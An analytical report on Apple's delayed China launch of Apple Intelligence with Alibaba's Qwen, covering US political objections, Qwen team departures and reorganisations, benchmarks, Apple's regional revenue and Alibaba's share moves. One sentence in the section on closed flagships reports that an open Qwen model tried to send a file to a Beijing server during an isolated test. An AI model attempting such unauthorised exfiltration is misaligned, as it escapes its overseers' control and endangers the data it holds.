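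Some members of Congress want companies to treat the Pentagon's list as a general ban. After the June listing, the House select committee on China said that no American company should do business with the listed companies (Michigan Public, 2026). That would include Apple, but the committee's statement isn't law.

### Congress after the July registration

No congressional letter, hearing or bill specifically about Qwen on iPhones appears to have received wide attention since the CAC registered Apple Intelligence in July 2026. Officials may have kept raising the matter privately, as they did in 2025.

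Senators did write to Apple that month about a different Chinese purchase, memory chips from CXMT and YMTC. *US lawmakers ask Apple to drop plans to source chips* (Kapoor 2026, Prokerala) reports that a bipartisan group led by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, urged Apple not to buy the chips, even for devices sold only in China. The senators argued that these chips could eventually enter Apple's global supply chain, and asked Apple to confirm by 21 August that it would not use them.

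The letter shows that some senators do not accept "only for China" as an excuse for working with a company on the Pentagon's list. They could object to Qwen on the same grounds. But their practical concern was that parts could end up in phones sold elsewhere. Alibaba's service is less likely to spread this way because it is only in the Chinese version, although people will take some of those phones abroad.

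### How strong is the case against the deal?

Critics are right that the partnership helps Alibaba. Qwen is built into the iPhone, and some of Siri's answers link to Alibaba's app. If Alibaba keeps the promise not to train on users' requests, that reduces Krishnamoorthi's concern about data. The promise doesn't address Allen's objection, because Alibaba could still gain customers and money.

It is less clear how much this matters to the AI race. Alibaba's Qwen models were already among the world's most downloaded, and Chinese iPhone owners could use Alibaba's app without Apple's help. Refusing the deal would have denied Alibaba a famous customer, but it wouldn't have given people in China an uncensored chatbot.

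The concern about Apple's dependence on Beijing looks better founded. Apple now needs government approval to update its AI models in China, and Alibaba reportedly helped build the content filter. Apple had already accepted Chinese control over parts of its business, such as its local iCloud service, but Apple Intelligence extends that control to software that can rewrite or summarise users' text.

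Apple's main defence is that it had few lawful choices. ChatGPT was unavailable in China, and the Chinese government expected Apple to have a local partner, according to heise online. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Apple had "much more to lose than Alibaba" by abandoning the deal (quoted by Yang).

Officials in Washington would probably have objected to another Chinese partner too. Baidu and Tencent are now also on the Pentagon's list, and DeepSeek and Zhipu appear in the distillation advisory. ByteDance was not among the June additions to the list or the six companies in the advisory, but it had spent years fighting American demands over TikTok.

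"No lawful alternative" is too strong, because Apple could have left out the outside chatbot and asked the CAC to approve only Apple's own features. Users would still have had most of the features in the November beta. This option may have looked less realistic in early 2025, when Apple was reportedly leaning towards its partners' models. Apple would also have remained subject to Chinese censorship rules.

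### Did American pressure delay the launch?

There is no public evidence that the objections in Washington delayed the launch. By the time The New York Times published its report, Bloomberg had already suggested that the features would miss May 2025. Apple also lacked the CAC's approval, so it could not have launched then even if the White House had been satisfied.

Apple apparently continued with its application after the scrutiny became public, and the Shanghai office may have accepted the filing a month later, on 16 June 2025. The Pentagon's listing in June 2026 didn't stop the process either. The CAC cleared the service exactly one month after the listing, a step that Li (2026) called a key regulatory milestone in *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration*. MIIT renewed the iPhone permits three weeks after the distillation advisory, and Euronews reported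 in November that testing had started in China.

American policy may have affected the partnership indirectly through the trade war, which reportedly led the CAC to stall the application in 2025. The CAC would have been responding to general tensions with Washington rather than to American objections to Alibaba.

Washington's criticism could also have encouraged Apple to train its own Chinese model and rely less on Alibaba's. If so, it may have caused some delay, since a new model would need development and testing. However, no report gives this as Apple's reason, and Apple had other good reasons to want its own model. Apple still openly acknowledged Alibaba's role, naming Qwen in its October announcement, less than five months after the Pentagon put Alibaba on the list.

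## What trouble did Alibaba's Qwen team have, and did it affect the Apple deal?

Alibaba's Qwen team first had to persuade the rest of the company to use its models. Then it had to catch up with DeepSeek, and in early 2026 it lost three senior people in about two months. There appears to be no report that any of this delayed Apple Intelligence in China, and the dates make a long delay unlikely.

### Qwen's slow start inside Alibaba

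When Alibaba announced its first Qwen models in 2023, it said it would build them into its own businesses "in the near future". Employees told The Information that this took longer than planned. Each of Alibaba's six business units made its own decisions about buying technology, so teams building AI products didn't have to use Qwen. Some thought so little of it that they kept using Meta's Llama well into 2024.

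Some Alibaba apps later used R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Lucia describes its use at Fliggy and Alibaba.com as experiments. The Information writes that some apps adopted it to power their AI features, which sounds more serious.

The same article, as quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter, also said that Alibaba's business units had "switched over completely to Qwen". This is hard to reconcile with the apps that had recently chosen R1, unless they had already switched back. Lucia dates the start of the change to late 2024, when more teams inside the company began to favor a new version, Qwen2.5.

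### How open models won over developers

Because Alibaba published Qwen's weights, developers could train a model further on specialised material such as legal documents and use it without sending data to Alibaba. Developers published their own versions and passed improvements back to the Qwen team, which credited this feedback when it improved Qwen2.5's language, coding and mathematics.

The range of sizes also helped. Alibaba's open models ran from 500 million to 235 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), according to KrASIA's translation of a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Small models can run on modest equipment instead of the powerful servers the largest ones need. Business users told The Information that they preferred Alibaba to DeepSeek partly because Alibaba's smaller models cost less to run than DeepSeek's R1.

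Alibaba hoped to earn money indirectly from its free models. Some organisations that adopted one later bought related services from Alibaba Cloud. KrASIA notes that the financial value is hard to measure, and that Meta had little visible return from the billions it spent on Llama.

### DeepSeek and the rush to finish Qwen3

According to Caixin (2025), DeepSeek surprised China's largest technology companies by building its model with only about 2,000 specialised chips. Tencent quickly added R1 to its own chatbot, Yuanbao. Alibaba focused on computing infrastructure and its own open models, and promised to invest 380 billion yuan ($52.9 billion) over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade.

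Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, repeatedly asked executives for updates on the next model, Qwen3. He had largely disappeared from public view for several years after a clash with the government (Fortune, 2025), so his questions probably added to the pressure on the team. Lucia, citing The Information, writes that employees kept mattresses under their desks for naps and that some slept only a few hours in the final week.

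Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025 as a set of eight open models that could reason slowly through hard problems or answer easy ones quickly. The rush ended just before May, the earliest month in which Apple reportedly hoped to launch in China.

### Why a lower running cost matters for iPhones

The largest open Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them, or about 9%, to process each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. Much of the model consists of separate blocks, the "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. An ordinary model uses all its parameters every time.

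As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it generates. This model therefore needs 44 billion operations per token, compared with 470 billion if it used all its parameters. A 300-token answer takes about 13 trillion operations instead of 141 trillion.

If 10 million iPhone owners each asked Qwen five questions a day, Alibaba's servers would have to generate 50 million answers daily, so even a small saving on each would matter. Speed matters too, because people expect an assistant to reply within seconds.

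The design reduces computation much more than memory use. A server still has to keep all 235 billion parameters available, because the next token may require any of them. A model this large is therefore far too big for a phone. Neither Apple nor Alibaba has said which Qwen model handles iPhone users' requests. It may well be a newer one, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba used the same kind of design for its November 2026 flagship.

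### The departures of early 2026

Binyuan Hui, a senior researcher who worked on coding, left in January 2026, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical leader, submitted his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March, as Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* recounts. Early the next morning, Beijing time, he announced on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Bowen Yu, the head of post-training, left at about the same time, and several younger researchers reportedly resigned too.

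On 4 March, Lin was still in talks with Alibaba's management, so it was unclear whether he would leave. Six days later, Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reported that he had left.

Lin had joined Alibaba in 2019 and had led Qwen's technical work since 2022. Several team members told 36Kr that his leadership was a central reason for the team's success, especially as it had fewer resources than some competitors. The core team had just over 100 people, while ByteDance's equivalent reportedly had close to 2,000. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because other teams in Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba research unit that included Qwen, also worked on models.

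### What the dispute was about

Alibaba did not publicly explain Lin's departure. The most detailed account, 36Kr's report on an emergency staff meeting at Tongyi Lab on 4 March, relies heavily on unnamed employees. The report describes three overlapping complaints but does not establish which, if any, made Lin resign.

One concerned a planned reorganisation. Lin had wanted since 2025 to bring the people working on language, images, video and code closer together, because he thought this would make training more efficient. His team proposed merging with the team behind Tongyi Wanxiang, but the proposal failed. The lab then reportedly planned to divide Qwen's staff by stage of work, such as pre-training (the first and largest stage of a model's training) and post-training, and to merge each group with other teams in the lab. Under this plan, Lin would probably no longer have controlled a model's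 development from beginning to end.

Hiring was another source of tension. Hao Zhou had recently joined from Google DeepMind, where he had contributed to Gemini 3.0. He reported directly to Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, and many employees expected him to lead post-training, which was Yu's job. There was also a rumour that he would replace Lin, but 36Kr found that his role was still under discussion. Employees also complained about limits on how many people they could hire.

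They were also angry about computing power. Start-ups and other outside customers could easily buy it from Alibaba Cloud, while the company's own researchers did not have enough. Alibaba had a commercial reason to serve paying customers first, but a shortage of chips slows a model team, which can run fewer experiments and may have to wait to train the next version.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, and two other executives answered questions at the meeting. They said Qwen was expanding and the changes had nothing to do with internal politics. Jiang Fang, the head of personnel, admitted that management had not communicated well enough. Zhou Jingren attributed the shortage of computing power to "historical factors" and mentioned a broader plan, but gave no details.

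### New leaders and repeated reorganisations

Wu took more direct control over the next three months. On 5 March he told staff he would coordinate a task force on Alibaba's main AI models with Zhou Jingren and Wu Zeming, the company's chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). Eleven days later, Alibaba put Tongyi Lab, Qwen and several other AI businesses into a new group called Alibaba Token Hub. Reuters reported that Wu told staff he would lead it directly.

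On 8 April Alibaba turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit under Zhou Jingren, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). Two months later it merged that unit with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which also reports to Wu. DIGITIMES suggested the merger could reduce duplicated work, since both groups had been developing video models. Alibaba had not given that reason.

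Alibaba eventually chose an insider, Dayiheng Liu, to lead the Qwen language model team, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu had spoken for the team when it questioned management at the March meeting. His appointment may have reassured some of those who stayed, though it doesn't show that Alibaba accepted the team's complaints.

Alibaba is probably still short of computing power. On 19 November, Wu told investors that extra capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of model development "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Alibaba was also training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed itself, which could make it less dependent on other suppliers.

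### Fewer open flagships

Alibaba has also restricted access to its best models. Qwen4-Max, its flagship since 16 November 2026, is available only through Alibaba's apps and paid developer service. The company plans to publish smaller models from the same series, according to Сизов's *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (2026).

Alibaba had been withholding the weights of its top models since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so this should not be blamed on Lin's departure. The policy has not been entirely consistent. Alibaba allowed wider use of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but hosted AI services and coding assistants built on it needed a separate licence if they earned more than $50 million a year, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B had an ordinary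 open-source licence.

Keeping a model's weights closed helps a company charge for access and stops outsiders from removing the model's safeguards. Safety had become a more pressing concern by November, after the AI company Cohere reported in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Alibaba said it had removed data from Qwen4-Max's training that would have made the model better at cyberattacks.

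Closing the flagship makes little practical difference to the iPhone, because Alibaba runs Qwen for Apple's users on its own servers.

### Qwen's standing in late 2026

Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models, but Alibaba's best model is not the strongest in China. Qwen models were downloaded 2 billion times on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Fortune (2026) reported 3 billion downloads, which CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) says is the total across all platforms. By Alibaba's count, developers had made more than 300,000 models based on Qwen.

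Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba said Qwen4-Max outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, on coding tests. Alibaba's own charts showed more mixed results. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test, just above Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but 48.5 on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, well below Opus 5.5 (59.6) and Kimi K3.1 (67.2).

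Artificial Analysis (2026), which independently tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. More than half of the index relies on questions or answers that developers can't see, which makes it harder to train a model for the test.

| Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
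| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 43 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, September version | Alibaba | 34 |

Qwen4-Max scored much higher than its predecessor but still 15 points below October's leader. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so Qwen4-Max's gap to the leader has grown. The Qwen4-Max score comes from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the older Qwen model's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, and the other scores date from October.

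The difference looks smaller when ordinary users judge the answers. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Qwen 3.8 Max ranked 26th overall in the week to 22 November, with 1,484 points against the leader's 1,527, according to 凤凰网. On the usual Elo scale, a 43-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Many questions to Siri are probably closer to these everyday questions than to research-level physics.

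### Did the turmoil delay Apple's launch?

The departures cannot explain the original delay, because Apple had missed its first target ten months before Lin resigned. The rest of the timetable also gives little reason to blame them:

| Date | Qwen team | Apple Intelligence in China |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Under pressure from DeepSeek | Joe Tsai confirms the partnership |
| April–May 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3 | Earliest reported target passes |
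| January 2026 | Hui leaves | Apple lacks approval |
| 3–4 March 2026 | Lin and Yu resign | Apple lacks approval |
| 30 March 2026 | Alibaba is reorganising its AI businesses | Features appear by mistake |
| 8 June 2026 | Alibaba forms Token Foundry | Apple lacks approval |
| 8 July 2026 | New structure in place for a month | CAC registers the service |
| 29 September 2026 | | MIIT renews the iPhone permits |
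| 4 November 2026 | | Developer testing begins |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max | Developer testing continues |

Less than four weeks after Lin resigned, Mark Gurman said the software had been ready for months. This is the best evidence that the Qwen team's trouble didn't affect the Apple deal. If he was right, most of the work was finished while Lin and Yu were still at Alibaba, and Apple was waiting for the regulator.

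Qwen already had its own registration, so the application that took so long was Apple's. The Mac guide that Apple withdrew in August suggests the integration was well advanced five months after the resignations.

The executives who spoke publicly for Alibaba about the Apple partnership also stayed. Tsai, who had announced the partnership, was still chairman, and Wu spoke for Alibaba when the companies confirmed the December launch, Xinhua reported.

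One investor told 36Kr that if the group really left, rebuilding the team could set Qwen back by six months to a year. 36Kr's report doesn't mention Apple. Five months later, Qwen3.8 Max scored 56 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, ten points more than the previous Qwen model and one point less than Moonshot's best, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. Some of that improvement came with an increase in the number of steps the model took, from 14 to 64 per task on one test of office work. The team might also have progressed faster with Lin.

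The trouble could still have had a smaller effect on Apple. Alibaba helped Apple train its Chinese model and reportedly built the content filter, but neither company has said which employees did this work. If some of them left or changed teams in March, later revisions could have taken longer. The trouble might also have given Apple another reason to rely on its own model, but only if Apple made that decision after it began.

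## What did the delay cost Apple and Alibaba?

Neither company has said what the delay cost. Apple's revenue in Greater China rose 28% in the fiscal year to September 2026, although iPhone owners on the mainland still had no Apple Intelligence. Any sales Apple lost because of the delay were too few to prevent a strong recovery. Alibaba's shares moved several times on news of the partnership, but other news also affected them, and the company has not disclosed what it earns from Apple.

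### Apple's sales in China

The early fear was that Chinese customers would choose brands that already offered AI. Apple's mainland shipments had fallen 17% in 2024, leaving it with about 15% of the market, according to Canalys. In January 2025 Tim Cook told investors that the iPhone 16 had done better in markets with Apple Intelligence than in those without it. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that the missing features hurt sales, but the two groups of markets differ in many other ways. Cook also attributed more than half of the latest quarter's fall in Chinese revenue to changes in dealers' inventory.

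Revenue stayed weak for most of 2025 and then recovered sharply:

| Quarter ending | Greater China revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $18.5 billion | −11% |
| March 2025 | $16.0 billion | −2% |
| June 2025 | $15.4 billion | +4% |
| September 2025 | $14.5 billion | −4% |
| December 2025 | $25.5 billion | +38% |
| March 2026 | $20.5 billion | +28% |
| June 2026 | $18.8 billion | +22% |
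| September 2026 | $17.5 billion | +21% |

Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements* give the revenue for the two December quarters. Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US financial regulator, gives the June quarters and nine-month totals. Subtracting the December and June quarters from those totals gives the March quarters. Capital Brief's *Apple shares swing as record sales, earnings beat offset by China miss* reports the September 2025 figure, and TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026) reports the latest figure.

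Greater China also includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Apple didn't need the CAC's approval, so the figures don't separate out the customers who were waiting. Even so, the region's revenue grew by 30% in the nine months to June 2026, compared with 11% in the Americas, where the features were available, and 16% for Apple as a whole.

### What caused the recovery?

Apple blamed the September 2025 decline mainly on a shortage of iPhones. It had made slightly fewer iPhone 16s than customers wanted, and demand for the new iPhone 17 also exceeded supply, according to the online broker Longport's summary of the earnings call. Cook also pointed to the late Chinese launch of a phone that uses only an eSIM, a built-in replacement for the removable SIM card. Some of these sales probably moved into the following quarter, when revenue grew at its fastest rate in several years, according to Song's *Apple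 posts record quarter as Greater China sales rebound*.

That 38% rise also looks larger because the same quarter a year earlier was so poor. Revenue grew about 23% over the two years from the December 2023 quarter, which is good but much less dramatic.

According to the 10-Q, the growth in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 came mainly from iPhone sales, with some help from a stronger renminbi, the Chinese currency. When the renminbi rises against the dollar, the same sales in China are worth more in Apple's accounts.

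Higher memory costs also affected the phone market in 2026. Chinese phone makers responded by planning more cautiously and favouring expensive models, according to Counterpoint Research, quoted in 观察者网's *苹果最新财报* (2026). Phone shipments in China fell by 10% in the third quarter, to a 14-year low. If Apple had shipped as many phones as a year earlier, its share would have risen by about a ninth, for example from 15% to 16.7%. Apple was short of memory too. It raised the prices of several products, according to 财联社's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), an account of its November earnings call with an abridged Chinese translation. Higher prices can increase revenue even when unit sales do not grow.

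Apple's sales grew 21% in the latest quarter but were about $1.2 billion below the $18.75 billion analysts had expected. The missing AI features could have contributed to the shortfall, but according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026), the quarter also included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales because Apple had changed its release schedule. Apple also could not make enough iPhones to meet demand. The shortfall therefore doesn't measure what the delay cost Apple.

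### Why lost sales could still be hidden

Measuring the cost would require knowing how many iPhones Apple would have sold in China with the AI features, which its actual sales don't show. A modest loss would be very hard to separate from the effects of changes in supply, exchange rates, prices and models.

No analyst's estimate of how much revenue the delay cost Apple appears to be public. As an example, if the features would have raised Greater China revenue by 2%, Apple would have lost roughly $1.6 billion, based on the approximately $82.4 billion it took in there in fiscal 2026. Growth for the year would have been between 30% and 31% instead of 28%, a difference too small for anyone outside the company to detect reliably.

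On the November call, Apple also reported a September-quarter record for mainland customers upgrading their iPhones, which suggests that many existing owners were willing to buy again without the features. But the record counts only people who already had an iPhone and bought another, so it doesn't measure how many others chose a Huawei or left Apple for one.

The delay may have done less damage because buyers could expect to get the features later through a software update and could install Chinese chatbots, including Alibaba's, in the meantime. A permanent absence of AI might have put off more customers.

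### What rival phones already offered

The Chinese brands' launches of 2023 and 2024 already included much of what Apple now plans to release:

- Vivo introduced its BlueLM models in late 2023 and used them in the assistant on its X100 phones. A year later it demonstrated PhoneGPT, an agent that could carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant.
- Oppo's Find X7, from January 2024, could remove objects from photographs and summarise phone calls. It could also run a version of the company's AndesGPT model on the phone.
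- Huawei built its Xiaoyi assistant into the HarmonyOS NEXT operating system in 2024. Users could drag text, pictures or documents onto it and ask for help with them.
- Xiaomi's HyperAI, part of its HyperOS 2 software from the same autumn, offered writing help, transcription, translated subtitles and image editing.

Object removal, call summaries and writing help are close equivalents of features in Apple's December release. Vivo's agent was more ambitious than anything in that release. This comparison covers only what the companies offered, and a feature that works in a demonstration may be unreliable in daily use.

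Alibaba is now also helping Apple's competitors. On 22 September 2026, it introduced Qwen Intelligence, a package for phone makers that want AI agents on their devices (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, published on Alibaba's own news site). Other brands' phones may have a more capable version of Qwen by the time iPhone owners get it.

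Still, Apple's revenue recovered while these rivals were clearly ahead in AI. Either most buyers cared more about other things, or the iPhone 17 was attractive enough to outweigh the missing features.

### How Alibaba's shares reacted

| Date | News | Reported share-price move |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2025 | Alibaba's confirmation of the partnership | Up as much as 9.2% |
| 19 May 2025 | Report of US scrutiny | Down as much as 4.8% |
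| July 2026 | CAC registration | Up 4%, according to The Next Web's headline |
| 31 October 2026 | Apple's and Alibaba's confirmation of a December launch | Markets closed for the weekend |

Alibaba's shares briefly rose 9.2% in February 2025, which looks like the best evidence that investors thought the Apple deal was valuable. But the shares had already gained 46% in the month to the previous day's close, adding nearly $87 billion to Alibaba's market value, Fortune reported. Those figures imply that the company was worth about $276 billion, so the 9.2% rise added around $25 billion. That is more than nine times the revenue from all of Alibaba's AI products in its latest quarter, so investors can't have been valuing Apple's likely payments alone. They were probably treating Apple's choice as a sign that Qwen was good and that other customers would follow.

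Some investors had reacted a day earlier, when The Information reported the partnership, so Thursday's jump may understate the effect of the Apple news. The full month's rally greatly overstates it, because DeepSeek's success was also lifting Chinese technology shares.

Alibaba's quarterly revenue disappointed investors in May 2025, days before the report of American scrutiny, and its shares were already falling when the report appeared. An index of large Chinese companies also dropped by as much as 1.4% that Monday. Yang noted that even after the fall, Alibaba's shares were up more than 40% since the start of the year.

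The July rise is hard to interpret because investors had known about the partnership for 17 months. If they thought approval was 80% likely, the approval would move the shares by only a fifth of what they believed the deal was worth. A small move could mean that the deal had little value or that investors had expected approval.

The same problem applies to October, since Bloomberg had reported the December launch two weeks before the companies confirmed it. EconoTimes' *Apple Plans China Qwen Tests as Citi Keeps Alibaba Buy Rating* (2026) reported a 2.54% rise over 24 hours in an Alibaba-linked contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency trading platform. The contract is a derivative with about $2.4 million of trading in a day, and it's no substitute for the share price.

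### Payment and exclusivity

Apple and Alibaba have not published the financial terms of their agreement. Apple might pay Alibaba a fee for each request or a flat fee. Alibaba might provide the service free in return for access to iPhone owners, or even pay Apple to be included on the iPhone.

Apple's other AI agreements don't settle whether it pays Alibaba. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Apple was not paying OpenAI for ChatGPT, because it considered the exposure valuable enough, and later that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model to support the new Siri. Qwen's place in the software is more like ChatGPT's, so an arrangement with little or no cash is plausible. But Alibaba also reportedly built a content filter and helped train Apple's Chinese model, and it may have charged for that work.

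The public terms, as reported in 信報's *AI丨阿里與蘋果達成合作 千問集成至Apple智能*, cover users' consent, accounts and data, but not money. Anyone who opens a Qwen account is a potential customer for Alibaba's shopping and travel services, and those customers could be worth more to the company than a fee from Apple.

There is no sign of a broad exclusive deal. Apple also uses Baidu, and Alibaba offers Qwen to other phone makers. The contract could still give Alibaba temporary exclusive rights to a narrower role, such as answering Siri's harder questions.

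### Will iPhone users bring Alibaba much cloud revenue?

Analysts have described how Alibaba could benefit from the deal but have not published an estimate of the amount. In May 2025 Catherine Lim of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that American resistance to the deal put some of Alibaba's potential cloud revenue at risk. She thought Alibaba might delay spending on research and infrastructure until the position was clearer. On 2 November 2026 the bank Citi kept its "Buy" rating on Alibaba and said wider use of Qwen could increase demand for inference, the computing needed to answer users' requests. That benefit depends on how often iPhone owners use Qwen.

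Alibaba's management said very little about Apple on the latest earnings call, on 19 November 2026. Eddie Wu mentioned Apple in one sentence of his prepared remarks, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). He said that Apple Intelligence, "deeply integrated" with Qwen, would reach Chinese users in December, and presented this as proof that leading partners recognised Qwen's abilities. The sentence came in his discussion of models, after he had covered cloud sales. He gave no forecast of users or revenue.

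Alibaba's AI business was growing quickly before ordinary iPhone owners could use Qwen through Siri. Its AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the quarter, and their revenue more than doubled year on year for the 13th quarter in a row. They made up 49% of Alibaba Cloud's recurring revenue from outside customers. The delay didn't stop this growth, though an earlier iPhone launch might have added to it.

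By a rough calculation, the partnership would directly add little to Alibaba's AI revenue. If 10 million iPhone owners asked five questions a day, as in the earlier example, 300-token answers would add up to 15 billion tokens daily. At an assumed price of 10 yuan per million tokens, that is 150,000 yuan a day, or about 55 million yuan a year. This is less than 0.1% of the roughly 72 billion yuan a year that Alibaba's AI products currently earn. Photos and long documents require more computing than short questions, but even ten times the revenue would be under 1%.

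Alibaba might not entirely welcome the extra demand either. Wu told investors that global demand for AI computing would exceed supply for several years. If Apple pays little or nothing, its users will take up capacity that Alibaba could sell to other customers. In that case, the delay may have saved Alibaba some money but deprived it of publicity and new users for its app.

### Who needed the deal more?

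Vey-Sern Ling, a banker, said in May 2025 that Apple had more to lose. He argued that it would "ultimately" need an AI partner in China or its phones would become less competitive. Apple's sales there were falling at the time. Alibaba, by contrast, had a cloud business, a shopping business and many other users for its models.

The recovery weakens the argument that Apple needed the features urgently, since it had its best growth in years without them. But Ling was talking about Apple abandoning the deal, and customers willing to wait for AI might not accept a phone that never gets it. Apple also received help with its Chinese model and, reportedly, with content controls. That help may have been harder to replace than the chatbot.

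The case that Alibaba needed Apple rests more on reputation. Apple's choice gave Qwen a famous customer when DeepSeek was getting most of the attention, and investors rewarded Alibaba for it. In early 2025, JPMorgan analysts reported concerns about whether Alibaba could make money from AI, and Chinese consumers and businesses were slow to pay for it. A place on the iPhone could help Alibaba reach many of the country's wealthier consumers. By late 2026 Alibaba needed that endorsement much less, because its AI revenue was growing fast and Qwen was already popular with developers around the world.

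Ling was probably right that Apple needed a Chinese partner more than Alibaba needed Apple. Apple had far more revenue at stake and fewer alternatives. But its need was less immediate than it seemed in May 2025. Over the next year, a good iPhone mattered more to Apple's Chinese sales than having AI on time.
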